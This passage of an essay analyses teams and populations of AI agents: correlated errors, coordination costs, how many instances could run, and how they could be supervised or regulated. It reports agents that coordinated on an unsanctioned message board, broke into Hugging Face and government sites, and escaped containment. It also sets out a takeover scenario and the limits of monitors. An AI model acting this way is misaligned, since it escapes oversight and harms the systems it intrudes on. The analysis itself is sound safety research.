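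In the discussion below the post, Dai used the example of a monopolist that doesn't know what its product is worth to each buyer. Suppose the product costs €10 to make, and is worth €30 to one buyer and €15 to another. The seller can't just ask them, because both buyers would name a low figure. It does best by charging €30, so the second buyer goes without a product worth €5 more to them than it costs to make. Two copies with the same values wouldn't have this problem, since neither gains by misleading the other.

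Others had made similar arguments. A commenter pointed out that Nick Bostrom had already written in *Superintelligence* that the parts of an AI needn't have preferences of their own. Dai recalled a paper by Carl Shulman about companies staffed by copies of emulated human brains. Such a company could copy one person for every job, which would give it staff who shared values but did some jobs badly, or it could pick the best person for each job and have staff whose values differed. Dai thought copies of an AGI could probably specialise and still share the same values.

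Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that copies can still have different information, and that sharing it takes work. When he worked in large companies, he struggled because the plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not because he disagreed with it. Dai thought this problem was much smaller than the problem of conflicting values, and Shah moved towards that view as they talked. But Dai still had some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

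For today's agents, Shah's first reaction looks right. Some of the programming agents in CooperBench carried on as if their partner's plan didn't exist, and some of Cursor's planners designed the same part of a database twice. None of them was bargaining for a better deal. Agents with shared values have no incentive to hide what they know from each other, but one agent still has to write it down, and another has to read it and act on it.

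### When a group counts as an agent

The philosopher Christian List has a test for agency that doesn't depend on weights. In his 2021 paper *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he took an account of groups that he had developed with Philip Pettit and applied it to AI. On this account, an agent has beliefs about how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its goals in light of its beliefs. Someone who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A company, a court or a state can meet them too.

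Many groups, such as the pedestrians on a street at a given moment, are not agents. In List's view, the same is true of workers who strike together and villagers who cooperate to provide something they all need. He thinks we have provisional grounds for calling a group an agent when we can't explain its behaviour well in any other way. Economists, for example, explain what a firm does by treating the firm itself as something that pursues profit.

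A group agent can even have a belief that all its members reject. Suppose three subagents check whether Lisbon's published charge is fit for the official's comparison. It has to be current, apply to households and exclude street cleaning. Each subagent thinks the charge fails a different one of these conditions and meets the other two, so all three would reject it. But if they vote on the conditions separately, each condition passes by two to one, and the team accepts the charge. List and Pettit proved more generally that a consistent group can't always take its view on each question from its members' views on that question.

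The first team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could reasonably be called a group agent. The team had the theorem as its goal and a graph of what it had proved and what remained, and each new proof changed what the agents did next. The graph also covered the whole project, while no single agent had a view of all of it. The pairs in CooperBench had no such shared record. For a small team under an orchestrator, we may not need the idea of a group agent, because the orchestrator's plan already explains most of what the team does.

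Even where List's account applies, it doesn't establish the single-agent model, in which the instances are only parts, with no aims of their own that could diverge. His examples are firms and states, which the workforce and polity models are based on, and he allows that the members of a group agent may disagree deeply and struggle for power. A team of AI copies could therefore be an agent in List's sense and still behave internally like a workforce or a polity.

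Whether a group looks like a single agent also depends on who is looking. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay on how AGIs might work together, points out that no single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees. Millions of humans did it together, through cultural evolution. A chimpanzee might reasonably think of humanity as one very capable opponent, but that view would explain little about how humans treat one another.

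Whether a team counts as a single agent matters for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, along with any members who knowingly carried out, authorised or designed what it did. A team of AI agents could leave a similar gap in responsibility. In the consultancy experiment, an agent that only ran web searches may not have known that it was helping a bank to target poor borrowers. But List warns that wanting to fill such a gap isn't enough to make something fit to be blamed.

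### Thirty agents and one branch name

Anthropic's experiments show how alike copies can be. The branch name "mvp-game-loop", which 18 of 30 agents chose, and the repeated story title are two examples. In another test, researchers told a group of agents to work together and asked each to create something impressive. More than half decided to build either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

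Two more results show that agents can behave identically without any unity. The agents that all defected in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ruined their total reward, even though they could communicate. With the payoffs from *CoopEval*, a single agent playing both sides would cooperate and collect 4 points a round instead of 2.

Anthropic also asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they all wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second, a strategy that works only if no other agent uses it. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent in charge of all the jobs would have put them in order and submitted them in turn.

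It is less clear how much of the sameness is unique to copies. Anthropic gives no figures for what 30 human programmers would have called the branch, and "MVP" (minimum viable product) and "game loop" are standard terms. The same question arose about *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, which found that each model tended to repeat itself and that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long identical passages.

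In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline. Two poems about autumn will be more alike than a poem and a recipe, whoever writes them. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but rewording the prompts reliably made the answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than its test groups did, because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claudes.

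### Four agents and a scattered set of facts

If a team were one agent, it could use everything its members know. Psychologists test this in human groups with a "hidden profile". Suppose four people are choosing between two job candidates, Ana and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ana's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Each person sees three points for Ana and one for Ben, but together they have three for Ana and four for Ben. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and take one another's facts seriously.

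Anthropic gave problems of this type, about hiring, investment and buying property, to groups of four agents, which discussed each case and then voted between two options. Across 400 cases per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Ties could explain some of the shortfall, since four agents can split evenly. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

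The agents could therefore work out the right answer from the facts, and each group had all the facts between its members, but most groups failed to combine them. Human groups fail in the same way when members don't share what only they know or don't press the point once a consensus has formed. The result for Mythos 5 suggests that better models can close much of the gap. Its groups still chose wrongly or failed to reach a majority about one time in seven, on tasks that a single agent would almost always have got right.

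Teams also waste expertise they know they have. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues found that self-organising teams consistently did worse than their best member, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning tasks. Telling the team who the expert was didn't solve the problem. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and did so more in larger teams, but this also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead. A single agent that knew which of its sources was reliable would have little reason to compromise between them.

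### What a thousand similar opinions are worth

Agents that make correlated errors are worth less as second opinions, and a short formula shows how much less. Suppose n agents all estimate the same thing, say what a household in Seoul pays for rubbish collection, and the team averages their answers. Each agent's error has a variance of σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r. To find the variance of the average, add n variances of σ² to n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then divide by n²:

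variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of k fully independent opinions would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the n agents are worth:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Ten agents count as ten independent ones if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0, and as one if r is 1. For values in between, the effective number stays below 1/r however many agents the team adds. With an illustrative r of 0.3, ten agents count as 2.7 and a thousand as 3.3. If a typical agent's estimate is off by €20, averaging ten independent estimates would cut the error to about €6, but averaging ten of these agents' estimates cuts it only to about €12, and averaging a thousand to about €11.

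All of this assumes that the agents answer the same question. The official's four subagents each research a different city, so they don't give four opinions on one question. Similarly, 1,000 agents proving different lemmas can still do 1,000 agents' work. The formula also assumes that all agents are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated.

Shared weights are only one cause of correlated errors among agents. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates errors in a source from errors that agents make while reading it. If Seoul's website gives the wrong fee, agents from ten different companies will all report it. Adding agents can average out only the reading errors they don't share.

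### How alike the errors are

Researchers have measured r for several kinds of task, and most values are above 0.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

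People also make mistakes together, partly because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli estimated that ten human judges would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew simulated judges from a pool of human answers, but it suggests that the models were more alike than people are.

Other studies compare copies of one model with different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. The copies' answers varied around the same wrong figure, so averaging removed the scatter but not the shared error. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product descriptions, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family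 and 0.34 between families.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues made the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is best known for finding that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. That 60% is a rate of agreement, so it can't be used as r in the formula. The study's other test, in which twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, is a better fit. The gaps between the models' ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. This may be somewhat too high, because a quirk in the human's rating would show up as a shared error in every model. The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

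The table shows what the formula implies for each value of r. Most of the team sizes are larger than any the researchers tested.

| Where r comes from | r | Ten agents count as | A thousand count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Nine models judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| One model family checking product descriptions | 0.53 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Different small models making estimates | 0.59 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
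| Twenty models rating résumés | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One small model making estimates repeatedly | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Agents that carry out longer tasks can fail together just as often. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two instances of one model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures was 0.92. The two worked in sequence, so one agent's failure may have caused some of the other's, but a control pair that couldn't communicate also failed together far more often than expected by chance.

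*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found a weaker version of the same effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Three copies of a Claude model, each trying to infer a teammate's thinking, were all wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

### Votes, and teams of different models

The formula describes averages well but can mislead when a team takes a majority vote. Suppose two teams answer yes-or-no questions, and each agent is wrong on 20% of them. In the first team, no agent gets the easier half of the questions wrong, and each has a 40% chance of error on the other half. In the second, each agent has a 10% chance of error on four fifths of the questions and a 60% chance on the remaining fifth. The correlation is 0.25 in both teams. Yet if the teams are large enough, the first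 team's majority will almost always be right, while the second team's will be wrong on nearly all of the difficult fifth. *Odds Law* (2026) and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) both prove the general result that a vote's accuracy is limited by how often something pushes most of the agents towards the wrong answer.

Using different models is the obvious remedy, and sometimes it works well. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones, although they tested only small models.

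Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, were less encouraging. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' internal states, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method it rose slightly. The rate depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation:

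rate = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. Two models that each accept 25%, with a correlation of 0.36, will both accept the same 13.0% of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family that accepts 30% might lower the correlation to 0.26, but both models would still accept the same 12.7%, because the new model's lower accuracy offsets almost all the benefit of the lower correlation.

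Copies are more useful when they are searching for something they can recognise. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected one to eight copies of a Qwen model through a shared store of findings and gave them difficult web searches. As copies were added, the group's combined answer improved substantially, and each copy's own accuracy rose until there were about five. The copies kept taking different paths, so one could find a page the others had missed.

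### Similar errors, separate agents

The single-agent model fits a small team under an orchestrator fairly well. The goal comes from one source, the orchestrator remains until the job is done, and the harness can discard any subagent that has reported back. The subagents have shown little sign of pursuing goals different from the orchestrator's. But this unity comes mostly from the instructions, as the fight between the three copies showed.

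Copies make very similar mistakes, but correlated errors can't distinguish one agent from many similar ones. The two judges in Kohli's panel with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies and had never exchanged a message. Students who learn from the same faulty textbook can give the same wrong answer without acting together. A group can also act together while its members make different mistakes, which is what Cursor hoped for when it stacked reviewers that saw different material.

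The typical failures are also mixed evidence that the system is a single agent. The flood of job requests is close to what we would expect of a single agent, which would act on one bad idea everywhere with nobody to object. The duplicated designs at Cursor and the unused facts in the hidden-profile test are harder to explain this way. An agent with a single memory would know what it had already designed, and it would have all four points in Ben's favour available when it chose.

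## What would change with millions of instances?

OpenAI's team of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem is among the largest described so far. Arguments about populations of AI copies usually concern millions, or hundreds of millions. Those numbers are estimates of how many copies the available hardware could run, regardless of whether the copies could do anything useful together.

### From training a model to running copies

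Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough hardware to run many copies. In his 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky estimated how many, using figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. That gives 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The company could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google.

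This estimate measures total work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. Hardware that took a year to train the model could run about 300 million copies at once, while hardware that took three months could run 1.2 billion. The computing power assumed for each copy matters just as much. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ was a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that figure to hers would cut the 300 million to 30 million. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would raise the total instead.

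Amodei reasoned the same way in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, writing that the resources used to train a model could run "millions of instances" of it. He based this on the computing clusters that companies were expected to have by about 2027, and he repeated the estimate in 2026. He also expects each copy to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, except when it has to wait for the physical world or for other software. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people.

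A newer estimate, from Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), is based on chip supply. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, to calculate how many AI chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. They then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run, counting one continuously running session as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 million to 171 million agents on the most capable models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they would match the hours of roughly 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

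These totals assume that all the chips run agents, but companies also need chips for training and experiments. When Li and Bye estimated revenue, they assumed that only 20% of the computing would serve paying customers. Applying that share here leaves 7 million to 34 million agents. Delays in building data centres could lower the number further, and there may not be enough paid work for so many agents. But capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

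Changing the method can change the answer by much more than that. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, mentions an older method that divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. This gave about 100,000 workers for OpenAI, roughly 1/500 as many as Epoch AI's own method. *Counting AGIs* collects other forecasts, which range from Tom Davidson's 3 million copies of GPT-5 to Leopold Aschenbrenner's "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents" soon after the first AGI.

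Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* observes that companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs a few dozen. If a company trained a model on 30,000 chips and each instance needed 30, the same chips could run only 1,000 instances. This number is probably low because it counts loaded sets of weights, each of which can process many separate contexts at once.

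### Running at once and working together

If 30 million people each have an agent sorting their email, 30 million instances are running at once on separate jobs, and none of them needs any information about the others. Most of the capacity that Li and Bye describe would probably go to jobs like these.

*AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of AI progress, is about copies that share a goal. Its *Compute Forecast* estimates that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies on AI research, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That many copies would be a hundred times the size of the Navier–Stokes team, so the forecast depends much more on teamwork than an estimate of total capacity does.

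In Karnofsky's argument, copies that work for different customers would have to join forces, which is harder still. In a footnote, Cold Takes suggests that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. Evidence from today's teams suggests that setting up a channel is easier than coordinating through it. Pairs of coding agents in CooperBench could message each other freely, and many still built features that didn't fit together.

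Agents that start out separate can still become a team. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a shared space in July 2026 were supposed to work individually. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, reports that they exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OpenAI agents had much the same goal from the start, but the agents of 30 million different customers would not.

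### A million agents in layers

A million agents can form about 500 billion pairs. If each pair exchanged one 100-token message, the total would be 50 trillion tokens, 25,000 times as many as Anthropic's team of 1,000 wrote to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. One orchestrator also could not read a million reports. A team of this size working on interdependent parts would need layers of managers.

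If each manager has ten subordinates, a million workers are six layers below the top agent, so an instruction from the top reaches them after six handoffs. If each handoff preserves 95% of what matters, about 74% (0.95⁶) reaches the workers. With a hundred subordinates per manager, there are three layers, and about 86% (0.95³) reaches them. The 95% figure is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it.

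| Preserved at each handoff | Reaches the workers with ten subordinates per manager | With a hundred per manager |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 51% |
| 95% | 74% | 86% |
| 99% | 94% | 97% |

Larger groups also need fewer managers, about 10,000 instead of 111,000. But each manager has more to read. If every subordinate sends a 2,000-token report, a manager with ten subordinates reads 20,000 tokens, and a manager with a hundred reads 200,000, which would have filled the context window of Anthropic's 2025 Research system. Information can also be lost on the way back up. If each handoff preserves 95% of what matters, about 54% remains after a question goes down six layers and the answer returns.

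The calculation assumes that every handoff loses the same share and that nothing lost is recovered, but checks can recover some of it. If a check at each handoff restores half of what was lost, each handoff preserves 97.5% and six handoffs preserve 86%, as much as three without checks.

A shared record, such as the database in Martin's account of the 1,000 agents, can help even more, because workers can read the original instruction instead of the sixth retelling. But the record grows with the team. If a million agents each add one note of 100 tokens, the notes total 100 million tokens. No agent can read them all, so each has to search, and it can miss a note it doesn't know to look for.

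### Do coordination costs cap what numbers can achieve?

The failures of today's teams can be read as a warning about diminishing returns. The economist Phil Trammell makes a careful case for this view in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

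Some steps also have to wait for others. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, and one day of that work has to be done in sequence. Even if the rest divides perfectly, 1,000 agents need about 1.1 days. A million agents need just over one day, so the extra 999,000 save less than two and a half hours. Trammell's own example is a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to build and test each improvement before starting on the next.

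Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual economic models of research. The term covers whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, and he gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, automated research could accelerate as explosively as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more gradually. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is likely.

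Trammell also thinks the switch from human to AI researchers could bring a large, one-time jump in how many can work together, because copies don't need years of training before they can join a project. But their sameness is a handicap in research. In his example, quantum mechanics might have progressed faster with both Einstein and Niels Bohr working on it than with a hundred copies of Einstein.

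The evidence from smaller teams supports this view for work whose parts depend on one another. Kim and colleagues found that teams did worse than single agents on several kinds of task, and *Worse Together* reports that nine out of ten agents in its larger teams did nothing. Coordination overhead limits teams, but a population can achieve a lot without forming one. Almost all of the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI published in October came from single agents working on separate problems. A million agents could work on a million such problems without managers or handoffs, as long as there were enough problems worth solving.

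### The same failures with more reach

The failures also look more dangerous when more copies can have them at once. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into "unwanted global outcomes". For example, one of the agents that each requested access to a busy system 30 times a second would be only a nuisance, but a million of them would send 30 million requests a second without needing to communicate with each other.

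Correlated errors also make harm harder to predict. Suppose a million instances each do one task a day, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a harmful mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 tasks go wrong every day, and the number nearly always stays between 70 and 130, which a company can plan for. If the mistake is instead triggered by circumstances that affect every copy on the same day, the average is still 100 a day, but all million tasks go wrong together about once every 27 years, and none go wrong on other days. A week-long trial would almost certainly reveal no problem. Real populations fall somewhere between these extremes.

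In a hierarchy, the damage from a bad instruction depends on where it starts. With a million workers and ten subordinates per manager, a mistake by one of the lowest managers reaches ten workers, while a mistake by a manager just below the top reaches 100,000. A shared record keeps details from getting lost, but if everyone reads it, a mistake in it reaches all million workers.

Which part of an instruction gets lost on the way down also matters. Suppose the instruction is to delete duplicate customer records, except those that a court has asked the company to keep. A manager who condenses this will probably remember to include the deletion, since it is the point of the job, but the exception is easier to drop. The team could then preserve 95% of the instruction at every step and still delete the records the court asked for.

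A planned takeover of the kind Karnofsky describes in Cold Takes is different, because the copies would have to cooperate and keep quiet until they were ready. He allows for scattered incidents along the way, but expects the world to go on using AI. If each of a million copies had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of giving the plan away, about ten would do so each year. Poor coordination offers some protection here, provided people recognise the warnings and act on them.

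That protection may not last, because some of the limits on coordination are disappearing within months. Cursor's new harness beat its old one by a wide margin with the same models. Newer Claude models settle conflicts that older ones kept fighting over. Anthropic went from teams of 16 to a team of 1,000 in about nine months. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), the management researcher Ethan Mollick says he had expected people to design teams of agents as carefully as they build companies, but he now thinks that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do".

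Mollick's main example is the Navier–Stokes team, whose structure he calls remarkably thin. He gives too little credit to OpenAI's staff, who made the main strategic decisions. When he used Codex himself, it started three agents for one request and thirteen for a more detailed one. This is good evidence that people no longer have to plan small teams of agents, but we can't infer much from it about a million agents.

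Coordination overhead is therefore a good reason to doubt that a million agents on one job would achieve a thousand times as much as 1,000. It gives little reason to feel safe, though, because agents can overload a database just by all doing the same thing, without the coordination they would need to build one.

### Training for larger groups

Developers could also train agents to work in very large groups, but training them at that scale is expensive. The team of 1,000 wrote about $80,000 worth of tokens at Anthropic's launch price. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and 10,000 such attempts would cost $800 million at that price, though a developer pays less than its customers do. If a million agents each wrote as much, a single attempt would cost $80 million.

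According to research listed by Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the $80 million attempt would cost about $6 million after one year.

Working out which agents deserve credit for a result is far harder with a million agents than with ten, and cheaper tokens wouldn't help. Developers can train smaller teams and hope the skills carry over. Some probably will, such as writing a clear brief, but a team of ten is less likely to practise finding the right note among a million.

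Training could also make the copies less alike. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined groups of copies "fine-tuned to be especially good at particular tasks". Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually think more diversely than human teams, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain. That diversity would reduce the risk of every agent making the same mistake. Better teamwork alone might not reduce it, since it would also help agents carry out a bad instruction together.

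### Who could supervise them?

Supervision is already difficult with far fewer agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what their agents are doing.

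A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour. The agents in Anthropic's team of 1,000 wrote an average of 70,000 tokens an hour each, so it would take three or four readers to keep up with one agent. Reading the whole run would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Keeping up with a million such agents would take 3.5 million people reading around the clock.

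Hardly anyone needs to read a proof when Lean checks every step. Most work has no such checker, so developers use other AI systems as monitors and send people only the suspicious cases. If a million agents each take 100 actions an hour, and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it raises 100,000 false alarms an hour. If each takes a minute to dismiss, about 1,700 people have to be at work at any moment just to dismiss them. A large company could afford this, but reviewers who see almost nothing except false alarms may stop looking closely.

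### Should large swarms be illegal?

Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on AI agents, thinks that "large swarms of agents should be outlawed". He argues that agents need a person to keep track of what they do, which is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Besides the Hugging Face break-in, he cites OpenAI agents that attacked a code-sharing site and got into Australian government websites. Wright (2026) reports in *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* that others also want tighter rules.

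Davenport is right that people can't follow a thousand agents directly, and the figures from Anthropic's own staff support him. But even ten is too many if following them means reading what they write. His best example is also a hard case for his rule, because a law limiting team size would have treated OpenAI's 1,200 agents as 1,200 permitted teams of one until they found the message board.

A company could also obey the limit on team size and run a million agents in 100,000 teams of ten. The agents would still share the same weights and any error that came with those weights. To prevent that, the law would have to limit the total number of instances, which would also restrict the millions of agents that sort people's email. A ban on large teams would also have ruled out both Fermat runs and the Navier–Stokes proof.

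Davenport could fairly answer that a limit on numbers is simpler than a requirement for "good behaviour", which is hard to define and harder to check. Limiting what a large group can reach might be more useful. The internet, for example, was off limits to Anthropic's 1,000 agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an exercise that was supposed to contain them. Requiring strong containment for large groups would address that failure directly, but inspectors would need to be able to tell whether the containment worked.

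Containment isn't a solution for agents that have to deal with the outside world. In the essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach (2026) and Harry Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with all the fish, so fewer boats will turn back next time. They conclude that training each agent to behave well isn't enough if the agents that behave badly do better. They want developers to put as much effort into the rules and incentives that agents share as into the agents themselves.

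Somebody still has to enforce those rules. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few large platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among different institutions, as financial and other markets do, and asks whether a person harmed by the combined decisions of many agents could reach someone with the authority to put it right. If agents for hundreds of cities set their rubbish charges by copying one another, a household in Lisbon could end up paying too much. Lisbon could correct its own agent but not the others, and its agent might copy the same mistake again the following year.
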